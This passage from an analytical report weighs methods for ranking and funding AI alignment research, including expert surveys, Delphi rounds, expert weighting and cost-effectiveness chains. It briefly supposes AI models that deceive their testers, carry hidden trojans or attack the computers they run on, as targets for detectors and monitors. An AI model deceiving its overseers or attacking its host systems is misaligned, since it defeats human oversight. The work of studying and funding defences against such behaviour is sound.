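Theoretical research ranked low. The bottom three of the 76 areas all concern the mathematics of how models learn, and the last of them, on optimisation, scored 4.67 out of 25. Theory more closely linked to alignment did somewhat better. Decision theory came 53rd, formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a specification) 54th, and embedded agency (how a system can reason about a world it is part of) 59th. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a two-year limit puts long-term research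 at a disadvantage. The limit cannot fully explain the low scores, because the three people who rated the optimisation area gave it an average of only 2 on the importance statement, which had no deadline. They doubted that success in this area would make AI much safer.

### How many raters a ranking needs

The survey produced 546 assessments, about five per area. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either question, including everything under privacy, fairness, ethics and accountability. Of the 76 that remained, 29 had only three or four importance ratings, including eight of the top 15.

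With so few raters, one person can change an area's rank substantially. All three people who rated the importance of the top area gave it a 5. If one had given it a 3, its promise score would have been 18.4 and it would have come sixth. Rank is uncertain even for detecting hidden abilities, the area with the most raters. Its 16 raters largely agreed with one another, but a rough 95% interval for its promise score runs from 17 to 20, which covers every score from fourth place to 16th.

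Health researchers often rank research ideas with the CHNRI (Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative) method, in which many scientists answer yes, no or not sure to a few questions about each idea. Governments, UN agencies and foundations have used it in over 100 exercises, according to *Research priorities to address the global burden of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease*. In *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016) studied how large a panel needs to be. They drew thousands of random panels of different sizes from a group of 91 people who had scored 205 ideas about newborn health, and compared each panel's top 20 ideas with the full group's.

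Panels of 15 typically matched 12 of the top 20, and panels of 55 matched 15. Even larger panels did little better. Chance alone would produce about two matches. The order of the whole list stabilised with fewer people, reaching a rank correlation of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match) at 45. In the IAPS survey, only three areas had as many as 15 importance ratings. Its respondents used a different scale, so the health figures are only a guide. Still, they suggest that even a well-run repeat with 15 raters per area would get a substantial part of the top 20 wrong.

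A large panel can produce a stable ranking that is still wrong, and adding more people of the same kind does not correct a slant in who was asked. In the newborn exercise, researchers and non-researchers had only ten of their top 20 ideas in common, though part of that difference is noise from splitting the panel. Scorers in poorer countries were much more optimistic than those in rich ones about how much the ideas would reduce disease. Among the 43 IAPS respondents who described themselves, one worked mainly for a government and 84% were specialists in machine learning or computing.

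The broad pattern in the IAPS results is still usable. Evaluation methods scored well, with 14 or 15 raters, and several theoretical areas ranked in the lower half, with ten or more raters. A funder can reasonably use this evidence to sort areas into three or four tiers, but should not give one area more money than another because it ranked third and the other ninth. *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness*, a CHNRI exercise with 42 scorers, gives a 95% confidence interval with each score, which makes it harder to read too much into differences in rank.

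### A formula with cost and crowding

Promise doesn't account for how much work is already under way. It also treats an importance score of 5 as only 25% better than a 4, although the best research area might avert ten times as much harm as a good one. The second ranking addresses both problems.

It comes from RAND, an American research organisation, and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues rank 68 projects, some of them research and others policy. Their subject is AI security and not alignment as such, but the two overlap where an AI agent might attack the computers it runs on. The ranking took four stages:

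1. Five interviews, from 30 invitations, helped the researchers draw up a first list of 60 projects.
2. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society added ideas at a workshop. They scored each project's importance from 1 to 5 on their own and then discussed their reasons.
3. Seven other experts scored the effort each project would take, including its organisational difficulty.
4. Two researchers searched public sources for existing efforts of a serious size on each project.

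Gekker and colleagues then replaced the importance scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. They say that these values fit the descriptions in the scoring guide better than equal steps would. Finally they calculated

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

The "+1" stands for the new project. If three groups already work on a problem and nobody knows which is best, Gekker and colleagues expect a fourth group to contribute a quarter of the total.

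A single rater can change the result substantially. Suppose 14 raters all give a project a 4, its average effort is 4 and nobody is working on it. Its importance is 10 and its cost-effectiveness is 2.5. If one rater moves from 4 to 5, importance becomes (13 × 10 + 100) / 14, or 16.4, and cost-effectiveness rises by 64% to 4.1. On the original scale, the same change would have raised the average by less than 2%. Opposition counts for much less than enthusiasm. A rater who drops from 4 to 1 lowers importance only to 8.6, so five raters would have to drop that far to cancel out the one who moved up.

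If the two researchers then find one existing effort they had missed, the score halves. That first effort matters most, since going from four existing efforts to five lowers the score by only a sixth. The count depends on which efforts the researchers can find and which they consider serious. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted because company work is often secret.

The published results are about as fragile. A national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI systems ranked first for importance, with an average of 46.89. Because all the converted scores are whole numbers, nine is the only number of raters up to 14 that could produce this average. Four of the nine must have given the strategy a 5. If one of those four had given it a 4 instead, its average would have been 36.89 and it would have ranked seventh. The gap between first and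 tenth place is 12 points, less than the standard error of about 16 on the top score alone.

Ranking the projects by cost-effectiveness gives a very different order. An online hub of security guidance comes first with a score of 2.29, although it scores just 8.75 for importance. The deterrence strategy scores 0.18. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect a model and its data while the model runs, ranks fourth for importance but has the lowest cost-effectiveness of the 20 projects with published scores, at 0.02. Only two projects made the top ten on both measures.

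These figures imply a denominator of about 4 for the hub and about 2,000 for confidential computing. Importance varies far less, by a factor of about five across the 20 published projects. Gekker and colleagues report that the count of existing efforts had the least influence of the three inputs. The effort scores, which seven people gave, therefore probably have the most influence on which projects look like good value. Anyone who repeats the exercise should spend less time on scoring importance and more on estimating effort.

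Equal shares are also a crude way to allow for crowding. A second team that checks the first team's safety test may add more than the first did, because until then nobody knew whether the test worked. An area may be empty because competent people have tried it and given up. The formula favours the empty area in both cases. A ministry could ask specialists directly what one more team would add, and use the count of existing efforts only as background.

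The two rankings partly agree where they overlap. The IAPS respondents also rated confidential computing high on importance (4.57) and lower on tractability (3.43). Tests do well in both rankings, with specifications for expert attack exercises placing third of the 20 on cost-effectiveness. This agreement provides some confirmation, but the field is small and its members advise one another. For example, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, gave feedback on the IAPS survey and co-wrote the RAND and Irregular paper.

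### Raters with something to gain

Irregular sells attack exercises, security assessments and audits to AI companies and governments. In the published scores, protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies are the second most cost-effective project, and specifications for attack exercises are the third. Gekker and colleagues disclose that these recommendations match Irregular's services and could expand its market, and that its staff helped design the interviews and workshop. Two of the authors co-founded Irregular and own shares in it. Another, Everett Smith, co-founded a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents, and the paper's chapter on agents would also help that company.

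RAND managed the conflict through peer review. It chose reviewers with no financial interest in the outcome, gave them the full disclosure before they began, and asked them whether the method could systematically favour the conflicted parties and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. These are the right questions, and few rankings of research disclose conflicts so candidly. But reviewers can assess only the process they are shown, so they cannot tell how the list would have differed if different people had proposed the projects or different experts had attended the workshop.

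There is no sign that anyone at Irregular skewed the scores, and the people who best understand a security problem often earn their living from it. Academic researchers have a similar interest when they rate their own field, because a high ranking may bring grants. O'Brien and colleagues could not test whether this affected the ratings, since their survey was anonymous and respondents chose what to rate. They consider it a strong signal that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. The signal is weak, because few people spend years on a subject they consider pointless or hopeless.

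A government can partly address the problem by having every rater score some areas outside their own and recording who works on what. It can then publish each area's average score with and without the raters who stand to benefit, so that funders can see whether an area scores well only among its own researchers before they allocate money.

### Maps without scores

Many priority documents avoid these difficulties by not ranking anything. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. A planning committee combined existing research agendas into a draft, sent it to the participants and revised it over several rounds until it reflected broad agreement. The final document sorts research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. *The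 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* follows a similar process with people from 13 countries and adds a fourth area, society's resilience to failures and misuse.

The new edition also names urgent research for each of seven policy areas, including cyber misuse, child safety and loss of control. It does not score the areas, so a ministry that could fund only two would not learn which to choose. Contributors included people from OpenAI, Alibaba and the EU's AI Office, who would have found it much harder to agree on a ranking than on a list where they could add one priority without cutting another.

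A map is still useful alongside a ranking, first because it can show what the ranking leaves out. The 2026 edition calls for ways to measure how far AI systems are automating AI research. O'Brien and colleagues had a similar area on their list but dropped it because too few people rated it, so its absence from their ranking does not reflect its merits.

Some entries also help a funder decide what not to fund. The 2026 edition describes the science on child safety as fairly mature and the main obstacle as getting companies to adopt common standards. More generally, it attributes many recent incidents to a failure to use existing methods. If that is right, research grants in such areas will achieve little, however highly experts rate the problem, and the money would do more good spent on standards or enforcement.

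### Funding what the field underrates

The UK's Alignment Project rejects following expert opinion. It deliberately chose areas that, according to its research agenda, "the AI safety community currently underrates". It orders them roughly from theoretical to empirical, not by importance, and welcomes proposals on problems it has not listed.

Its choices differ from the IAPS ranking. Bergemann and Morris's grant is for the economics of rules and incentives, which the survey covers under two headings, ranked 56th and 64th. The Stanford project on optimisers belongs with the two lowest-ranked areas. LawZero's Scientist AI fits best under verifiable and robust AI architectures, ranked 45th.

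There is a good argument for funding areas that experts rank lower. Researchers, companies and foundations already fund and work on the areas that experts favour, so a government that adds to them may get less for each extra pound. Experts also tend to rate highly what they know how to do. The panel is unlikely to include an economist or physicist who could bring a new method to the problem. The Alignment Project organises its agenda by discipline to attract such people.

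Experts may also give an area low marks because it is poor, and outsiders can't easily tell a poor area from an underrated one. Funders also favour some areas over others. The Alignment Project acknowledges that its agenda covers some subjects in more detail because its own teams and collaborators work on them. Its examples are debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges, and other ways to oversee systems that people cannot easily check.

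A funder can make such a bet testable if, before choosing, it asks outside experts to score the areas, writes down its own scores, and explains each large difference. An explanation such as "Experts gave this area 2 for importance because they assume that training methods will stay as they are, and we do not" gives others a reason they can examine later, whereas "We think it is underrated" does not. The Alignment Project has published its choices but no scores of this kind.

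### Delphi rounds

Average scores don't show why experts disagree. In the IAPS survey, raters disagreed most about verifiable and robust AI architectures, which 12 of them scored on a five-point scale, with variances of 2.6 for importance and 3.0 for tractability. ARIA's £59m Safeguarded AI programme falls largely in this area. The raters may have disagreed about whether such architectures are possible, or they may have understood the description differently. Finding out which would take more than one round of scoring.

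The Delphi method is meant to separate real disagreement from misunderstanding. Experts give their ratings and reasons anonymously, read one another's answers, and then rate again. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. The second round lets people correct a misreading or respond to an argument, so any remaining disagreement is more likely to be real.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts, over three rounds in late 2025, how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100bn in losses. Assuming organisations carried on as they were, the average estimate was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Of the five most severe risks, AI with dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate, at 21.5% (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%).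 Assuming practical safety measures were in place, the average stayed above 10% for five risks.

These estimates give a research funder only half of an importance score, because they indicate which harms experts fear most but not how much of each harm any research would prevent. For example, environmental damage and unemployment are among the five risks that stay above 10%, and alignment research would do little about either. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The intervals describe uncertainty about the panel's average, and the true risk could lie well outside them.

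It is too early to tell from this study whether the extra rounds make answers more accurate, because the five years run to late 2030. There are grounds for caution. *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method: IV*, an earlier paper in the series by Yoshida's group, lists the conditions under which a crowd's judgement is useful, and one is that members do not influence each other. The Delphi method drops this condition by design after the first round. People who move towards the majority may have heard a better argument, or may just dislike being the exception. A funder should therefore keep the first-round scores and read the reasons people give for changing. If they cite a fact they had not known, the later score is probably better.

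### Weighting experts by their record

A simple average gives every expert equal weight. An alternative is to test the experts first and give more weight to those who do well. The best-known version is the Classical Model, developed by the risk analyst Roger Cooke. Analysts write calibration questions, also called seed questions, to which only the analysts know the answers. Experts respond with ranges, such as one they are 90% sure contains the true figure. They score well on calibration if their ranges contain the true figure about as often as they claim, and well on information if the ranges are narrow. Analysts multiply the two scores to get the weight for each expert's answers to the questions the government wants answered.

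In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), British researchers used the method to forecast food prices after Brexit. An independent facilitator tested the experts on past changes in food prices, then asked them about future ones. The two sets of questions were similar, so a good score on the first was a reason to trust an expert's answers to the second.

The weight given to each expert can change a funding decision. Suppose a project costs £8m and would be worth £40m if it succeeded. One expert puts the chance of success at 10% and another at 40%. With equal weights, the combined estimate is 25% and the expected benefit is £10m, which is more than the cost. If the first expert did much better on the calibration questions and gets four times the weight, the estimate falls to 16% and the expected benefit to £6.4m, which is less than the cost.

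The main evidence that weighting experts improves accuracy comes from 45 studies in which Cooke and Louis Goossens compared it with equal weights and with relying on the best expert alone. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that weighting beat equal weights in 44 of the 45 and was the best of the three in 27. It also criticises the comparison because Cooke and Goossens judged success with the same formula and the same calibration questions they had used to set the weights. A fair test would use some questions that played no part in setting the weights. Until a method has passed such a test, the result of 44 out of 45 overstates the case for it.

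Ten or so calibration questions are also too few to rank people reliably. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth nine times in ten will still miss two or more of ten questions about 26% of the time. An expert whose ranges contain it only seven times in ten will miss at most one about 15% of the time, and will then appear very well calibrated. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgements. Related questions make the problem worse. Ten questions about the test scores of one company's models provide less information than ten on separate subjects, because an expert who misjudges the company will get most of them wrong. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this.

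*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested weighting with AI models in place of human experts. A simple average was competitive when all the models were strong, but weighting had a clearer advantage when some were unreliable. If people behave similarly, a ministry with a small, carefully chosen panel will gain little from weights, whereas one that opens its survey to anyone could gain a good deal.

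For alignment, the harder task is finding calibration questions that test the right skill. Analysts could ask how new models scored on tests whose results are not yet public, whether a published method worked when another team tried it, or how many past grants met their milestones. People who answer these questions correctly know the field. It is not known whether they can also judge which research would prevent a disaster in 2035, because no one has a record of making such judgements correctly.

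The questions that funders care about would also have to change. No event could show that a respondent was wrong to "agree" that an area would significantly reduce severe harm. A funder could instead ask for the probability that $10m would produce, by the end of 2028, a method that detects planted deception in a new model at least nine times in ten. If it pays for the work, it will learn which experts were right and can give their answers more weight next time.

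More raters would cost little. If 50 people assessed each of the 105 IAPS areas for ten minutes, the work would take 875 hours and cost £87,500 at £100 an hour, about 0.3% of the Alignment Project's £27m. Finding qualified raters is harder. Only 11 respondents rated embedded agency, and there may not be 50 people in the world who could rate it well. For narrow subjects like this, a funder will learn more from long interviews with the few people who know the subject, and from asking researchers in neighbouring fields whether they find the arguments persuasive.

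## Estimating the cost-effectiveness of one programme

To estimate what a single programme is worth, an official can put a number on each step in its theory of change. A basic estimate for alignment research multiplies five numbers:

risk reduction = baseline risk × chance that the research succeeds × chance that developers adopt the result × share of the risk it then removes × additionality

Each number is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The adoption figure, for example, is the chance that developers use the method if it works.

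### Evidence for the five links

The baseline risk is the chance of the harm if the programme does not go ahead and everyone else carries on as planned. Surveys are the main source of estimates, and people disagree widely, from LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% to the researchers' median of at least 5%. The estimate also has to refer to the same harm as the rest of the calculation. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about catastrophes that kill more than a million people, so an official cannot put those answers into a formula that counts everyone in the country as a victim.

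A funder with a record of past projects can estimate the chance of success from the share that produced a method another team could reproduce. A new fund has to ask experts. O'Brien and colleagues collected ratings rather than probabilities, but they also asked respondents which indicators would best measure progress in each area. Such answers help a funder define success before anyone estimates its likelihood.

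Evidence on adoption includes how many developers took up earlier safety methods, how much extra computing power a new one would need, and how much it would reduce performance. Gekker and colleagues point out that cost, integration and lack of staff can delay or prevent the use of an available security fix. The first developers to adopt a safety method are probably the careful ones, who were already the least likely to cause an accident, so adoption by half of all developers may cover much less than half of the risk.

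The share of the risk that a programme would remove is the hardest figure to support. It helps to estimate separately how much of the risk the programme addresses and what fraction of that part it would remove. Suppose a fifth of the risk involves a model that deceives its testers, and a new detector would catch one in twenty of the cases that existing safeguards miss. The detector would then remove 1% of the risk. Researchers have no experiment for estimating the fifth, but they can test the one in twenty by planting deception in present models and checking how often the detector finds it, although later models may behave differently.

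Additionality has a literature of its own, most of it about research funding in general.

### A hypothetical £5m programme

A hypothetical £5m programme addresses a baseline risk of 1% that everyone in the United Kingdom, about 68 million people, dies. It has a 10% chance of success, a 30% chance of adoption and 40% additionality, and would remove 1% of the risk if it succeeded and was adopted. Multiplying these percentages gives a risk reduction of 1.2 in a million. At £2m a life, a round figure similar to those British departments have used, the benefit is £163m, which gives a benefit-cost ratio of 33 to 1. If the benefit arrives in ten years, the Treasury's 3.5% discount rate lowers the ratio to 23 to 1.

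Dividing each of the five links by three still leaves plausible estimates, such as a baseline risk of 0.33% and a 3.3% chance of success. Together, however, the five changes divide the result by 243, so the programme returns 0.13 to 1. It goes from an outstanding investment to one that wastes most of the money.

The official can check the estimate by working out the price it implies for reducing risk. If £5m lowers the risk by 1.2 in a million, lowering it by 0.1 percentage points would cost about £4.2bn ($5.6bn) at the same rate. Shulman and Thornley cautiously assumed that their package would cost up to $400bn to reduce the risk from all global catastrophes by the same amount. The programme may be 70 times better value than their package, since the best project in a field should beat the average, but the official ought to be able to explain why.

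A second check is whether the estimates change with the size of the budget. The hypothetical $10bn programme that only just broke even on Shulman and Thornley's values had the same 10% chance of success and 30% chance of adoption as the smaller one. It cost about 1,500 times as much and removed 5% of the risk instead of 1%. People who have to guess tend to choose round numbers, and 10% feels cautious whatever the programme's size. An official can guard against this by asking the same experts what a programme a tenth of the size would achieve.

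### Ranges instead of single figures

Giving each link a range instead of a single value shows the uncertainty in the estimate. Analysts usually run a simulation in which a computer picks a random value for each link from its range, multiplies the five values together and repeats this many thousands of times. If each link has only three equally likely values, there are 243 combinations, few enough to list. The ranges in this table are hypothetical, and their averages match the figures above.

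| Link | Low | Middle | High | Ratio at the low value | Ratio at the high value | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 3.3 | 78 | 0.03% |
| Success | 2% | 8% | 20% | 6.5 | 65 | 0.3% |
| Adoption | 10% | 30% | 50% | 11 | 54 | 0.9% |
| Share removed | 0.05% | 0.45% | 2.5% | 1.6 | 82 | 0.03% |
| Additionality | 20% | 40% | 60% | 16 | 49 | 1.2% |

The average over all 243 combinations is still 33 to 1, but the median is only about 3 to 1, and 79 combinations, almost a third, return less than they cost. The best 12 combinations account for 58% of the total benefit. Most of the case for the programme therefore depends on values at the top of the ranges, for which the experts have the least evidence.

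An official should also check whether the experts are estimating the average or the middle value of each range. If each expert gives the middle value because it seems the most typical, the product of their estimates is 5.9 to 1 instead of 33 to 1. Both figures are arithmetically correct, but a government that wants to do the most good on average needs the averages, and people asked for one number often give something closer to the middle value.

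The last three columns of the table are a sensitivity analysis that changes one link at a time and leaves the others at their averages. No single low value takes the ratio below 1, but the programme is less safe than this suggests, because testing one link at a time misses the effect of two low values together. If the baseline risk and the share removed are both at the bottom of their ranges, the ratio falls to 0.16.

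Both methods also assume that the links are independent. Suppose there are two equally likely cases. In one, the risk is 0.1% and developers are careful, so the chance of adoption is 50%. In the other, the risk is 1.9% and developers are careless, so the chance of adoption is 10%. The average risk is still 1% and the average chance of adoption is still 30%, but most of the risk is in the case where adoption is unlikely. Multiplying risk by adoption in each case before averaging lowers the ratio from 33 to 13. A correlation between carelessness and danger is plausible enough for an official to ask about it every time.

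### Which link to study first

Value-of-information analysis calculates how much better a decision would be if the official knew more before making it. Information is worth something only if it could change the decision. Learning the true value of any one link in the table would never lower the programme's estimated return below break-even, so if the only alternative is to leave the money unspent, none of these studies is worth paying for.

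Usually the money has another use. Suppose the department could instead spend the £5m on something that returns 4 to 1, or £20m. The share removed and the baseline risk now matter, because the programme returns only 1.6 to 1 if the share removed is at its low value and 3.3 to 1 if the baseline risk is. If the official learned that the share removed was at its low value, switching to the alternative would gain £11.8m. The chance of this is one in three, so perfect knowledge of the share removed is worth up to £3.9m. The same calculation gives £1.2m for the baseline risk and zero for the other three links, since the programme returns more than 4 to 1 even at their low values. The official should therefore study the share removed first, although a study of additionality might be easier to commission.

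A real study might tell a low share from a higher one correctly only 80% of the time. If it reports a low share, there is still a one in three chance that the share is higher, and the programme's average return is still 17 to 1. The official would fund the programme anyway, so the study is worthless. It would have to be right about 97% of the time to change the decision. A study is worth more when the programme is close to the funding threshold. Officials can save a good deal of money by writing down, before they commission a study, which result would lead them to refuse funding.

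### Published models of field-building

The most detailed published estimates for AI safety work are for field-building, or bringing people into the subject. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had models built for two groups of programmes. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers a prize, a workshop and a social event for working researchers. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers a fellowship, a summer course, a university group and undergraduate stipends.

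The unit of benefit is the quality-adjusted research-year, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of present-day work by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them). A professor counts as ten scientists and a doctoral student as a tenth of one. In the simplest example, $200,000 supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a scientist and working on a relevant topic for 58 years. The expected benefit is 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student, which gives 11.6 QARYs in total, or 58 per $1m. The full models also account for participants' ability, the relevance of their topics, the chance that they leave AI and a discount of 20% a year on later research.

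| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| *Comparison: funding a doctoral student for five years* | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| *Comparison: funding a scientist for one year* | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
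| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting trojans (hidden triggers in models) | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Conference workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Conference social event | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

These results depend heavily on judgements about relevance and ability. The funded scientist produces 84 QARYs in a year because the model assumes that the scientist has ten times the average ability and works on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. The prize would produce 490 QARYs instead of 26 if it were on a more relevant topic, even with $15,000 less in awards.

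The social event's score is hard to believe. The event cost about $15 for each of roughly 350 guests, counting anyone who stayed for more than five minutes, and the score implies about five months of quality-adjusted research per guest. The score is high because the model multiplies a small assumed shift in what people work on by whole careers and by the extra weight on professors. Even if the score were right, a funder could not repeat it across a hundred such events.

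The student model's assumptions are first-pass guesses, most of them made "following a short moment of thought". The model also estimates only how much research time the stipends produce, so a funder who wanted to know whether they reduce risk would still need to estimate how research time affects risk. Stopping at research time is partly a strength, because a funder can later count how many students became researchers but cannot count averted catastrophes.

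### Rethink Priorities' models

In November 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit, released a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model that estimates the final benefit of projects and compares work on extinction risk with work on global health and animal welfare. Users supply a range for each input, and the software draws 150,000 samples. The model also includes the chance that a project raises the risk it was supposed to lower. Rethink Priorities treats this chance as substantial for AI.

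When the model counts the distant future, the average return on reducing extinction risk swings between positive and negative from one run to the next. Rethink Priorities found that it settles only after billions of samples. In each sample, the software decides at random whether a project makes a difference. At the £5m programme's odds of 1.2 in a million, a run of 150,000 samples would most likely contain no successes. About five runs in six would put the benefit at zero, and the rest would put it at 181 to 1 or more. An analyst can avoid this problem by multiplying by the probabilities, as the chain does, instead of drawing events at random, but the programme's actual result would remain just as unpredictable.

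The 2023 model uses different inputs for different research subjects. For health and animal welfare, separate inputs cover whether a project finds an improvement and whether anyone adopts it. For extinction risk, the inputs are the chance that a project has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, and the proportion by which the yearly risk then changes. The chance of any effect does not distinguish research that fails from research that nobody adopts, so two users who disagree about that figure may not know whether they disagree about the research's success or its adoption.

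A newer model, released by Rethink Priorities in May 2026, divides donations among eight charitable funds, one of which pays for AI safety work. It runs the estimates through 14 sets of moral and factual assumptions and accounts for diminishing returns. The sums are small so far, with just over $700,000 distributed in the first round, according to Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund*. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, small changes in the split of total extinction risk among AI, biological and nuclear threats can shift significant parts of the allocation. For lack of data, the method also leaves out most of the effect that one funder's grants have on another's, which is a large part of what a government would want to know about additionality.

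### False precision and motivated inputs

Critics of such models complain that a figure like 33 to 1 suggests knowledge that nobody has, and that officials will pass it around a department without its caveats. Using ranges helps only partly. Rethink Priorities concedes that choosing a range for something deeply unknown can replace ignorance with an arbitrary assumption, and that no range covers a link the analyst forgot to include.

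Its reply is that people who avoid explicit models still rely on hidden assumptions, and that there is little reason to think the model in somebody's head is any better. This is a good reason to write the chain down. Two officials can then discover that they disagree only about adoption, which they might never learn by arguing about whether a programme is "promising". But it is not a reason to trust the answer, and a department that reports "somewhere between a loss and 100 to 1, depending mainly on the share removed" will mislead fewer people than one that reports 33.

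Bias is a more serious problem in a chain of estimates than in a single judgement because the errors multiply. Suppose an unbiased estimate of a programme's benefit-cost ratio is 0.5, and the department funds anything above 4. An applicant who overstates each of the five estimates in the chain by 52% will pass. Each number would still look honest, and the applicant may sincerely believe them all.

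The field-building models have this weakness, since the Center for AI Safety's staff helped to set the inputs for programmes that included its own. The staff did give the Center's summer course a low score, but the Center had already discontinued it. The Atlas Fellowship, which came last, was the one programme whose main organisers the staff had not consulted about the inputs. Rethink Priorities discloses that it has received grants from Longview Philanthropy, whose AI fund its 2026 model assesses. When a critic suggested that the team's background might have shaped that model, Rethink Priorities answered that the project's leader had started out in global health research. A team with mixed backgrounds gives some protection, but it is better to let critics enter their own numbers, and Rethink Priorities has published a tool for doing so.

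A government can go further by having different people estimate each link, without telling them the others' figures or the ratio the programme needs. It can also tell reviewers who stands to gain. Gekker and colleagues cite research finding that reviewers examine methods more closely when they know about authors' conflicts of interest.

### The optimiser's curse

Even when estimates are unbiased, the programme with the highest estimate is likely to be one that analysts overestimated. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Imagine twenty programmes that would each return 5 to 1. Analysts estimate each one, and each estimate is equally likely to be right, three times too low or three times too high. At least one programme will almost certainly appear to return 15 to 1. The funder chooses it and gets 5 to 1. The disappointment is larger when a funder compares more programmes or uses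 rougher estimates.

The standard correction is to move each estimate towards what similar programmes usually return, and to move rough estimates further. Suppose research programmes typically return 3 to 1, and nine in ten fall within a factor of ten of that. If the estimate of 33 to 1 is also accurate to within a factor of ten, it should get the same weight as the past record, and the corrected figure is about 10 to 1. If it is accurate only to within a factor of 100, it should get a fifth of the total weight, and the corrected figure is about 5 to 1. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* similarly argues that forecasts become more uncertain the further ahead they reach, so someone who follows the rules of probability may give long-term estimates less and less weight.

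The 3 to 1 ratio is difficult to estimate because nobody has a record of what alignment programmes return, and a figure from medical or industrial research may not apply. The direction of the correction is still clear, and a funder should be most suspicious of a programme whose estimate is both the highest and the least well supported.

Rethink Priorities uses a cruder safeguard in some of its calculations, giving less weight to the top 2.5% of simulated results. Completely ignoring the best six of the 243 combinations, or about 2.5%, would lower the £5m programme's return from 33 to 19. As Rethink Priorities admits, the threshold is a judgement call, and a different one would give different results.

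### Very small probabilities

Some people will accept every number in the chain and still object to spending £5m on a 1.2 in a million chance of making a difference. Improving any one road junction is unlikely to save a life this year, but a ministry that improves a thousand will certainly save some. A thousand alignment programmes like this one, however, would cost £5bn and lower the risk by at most 0.12 percentage points, leaving at least a 99.88% chance that they changed nothing.

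One reply is that governments already buy this kind of protection when they prepare for wars and epidemics that probably won't come. The comparison works better for the field as a whole than for one grant, because people are used to thinking about chances of around one in 800, here the chance of preventing a national catastrophe. An official who thinks that chance is worth £5bn has no reason to refuse a thousandth of it for £5m, but one who doesn't should not fund the £5m programme just because its cost looks trivial.

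The formula also leaves out possible harm, because no link in the chain can be negative. An equally small harm could easily cancel a benefit of 1.2 in a million. If 40% of the programmes that had any effect raised the risk by as much as the others lowered it, the return would fall from 33 to 6.5.

Very large stakes can make the calculation useless for choosing between programmes, because almost any programme would pass. If the official also counted future generations, and this made the benefit a hundred times larger, even the pessimistic version of the programme would return 13 to 1. Rethink Priorities acknowledges the same effect in its 2026 model, where any meaningful weight on the world more than 500 years from now gives the funds that work on catastrophes an enormous score. The worked example counts only people alive today, which is partly a moral decision but also keeps the answer dependent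 on whether the research works.

### Comparisons and thresholds

Many of these problems shrink when an official compares two alignment programmes. Suppose a second hypothetical programme costs £8m, has a 25% chance of success and a 10% chance of adoption, would remove 2% of the risk if adopted, and has 60% additionality. It achieves 1.6 times as much per pound as the £5m programme, whether the baseline risk is 10% or 0.01% and whatever a life is worth, because those figures are the same for both.

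The field-building results suggest that such rankings change less than the scores behind them. As the modellers added adjustments to the student model, the score of the undergraduate stipends went from 560 QARYs per $1m to 2,600, then 18,000, then 340, but the order of the four student programmes stayed the same. The order did change when the modellers varied the discount on later research. The student group, which includes doctoral students who will start work soon, ranks first if later research is worth very little and joint last if it is worth nearly as much as research today. Estimates for programmes that produce benefits at different times do not share all their inputs, and neither do estimates for programmes that address different dangers.

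Comparing two alignment programmes can't show whether either is better value than a hospital, so an official who needs to know that has to use a threshold. The last column of the table gives the threshold for each link, which is the value at which the £5m programme would break even. An official who accepts the other four figures only has to decide whether the baseline risk is above 0.03%, not whether it is 1% or 10%. LeCun would say it is not above 0.03%, and most of the researchers in the survey would say it is. However, the threshold depends on the other links. If the share removed is at its low value of 0.05%, the baseline risk has to exceed 0.6%, and a committee that had only agreed it was above 0.03% would need to discuss it again.

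## What public money adds, and whether it speeds up AI capabilities

The hypothetical £5m programme had an additionality of 40%. An official can estimate this figure by asking what would happen without the grant. Perhaps nobody would do the research, somebody would do it later, or another funder would pay for it at the same time.

Suppose the official puts these chances at 25%, 50% and 25%, and expects any delay to last three years. If the method will be useful for ten years before something better replaces it, having it three years sooner is worth 30% of its value. Additionality is then 25% + (50% × 30%), or 40%.

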